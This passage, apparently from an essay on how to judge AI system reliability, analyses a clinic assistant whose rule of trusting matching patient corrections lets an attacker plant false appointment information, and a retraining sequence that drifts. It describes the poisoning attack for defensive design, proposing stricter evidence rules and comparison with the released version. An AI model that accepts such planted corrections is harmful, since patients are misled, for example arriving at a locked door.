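of cases. If one in ten sets of matching corrections comes from an attacker, the rate rises to about 11%. The policy's reliability therefore depends on something that the clinic can't learn from honest patients, and an attacker who discovers the rule will make such sets more common. The assistant itself is like the demon's victim, since it drew a sensible conclusion from evidence that someone had arranged. That may excuse the assistant, but it doesn't excuse a developer who could have foreseen the attack. A better rule would require three patients with different confirmed appointments, which is harder to fake. The outcome standard would find the problem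 only after patients had arrived at a locked door, or later still if the attacker had planted something that patients rarely ask about.

The drifting sequence follows the one-point rule, which lets small losses add up. Comparing each version with the released one would stop the drift. The problem comes more from assessing each retraining separately than from the choice of standard, because an evaluator can judge outcomes, reliability or conformity for either a single retraining or the whole series.
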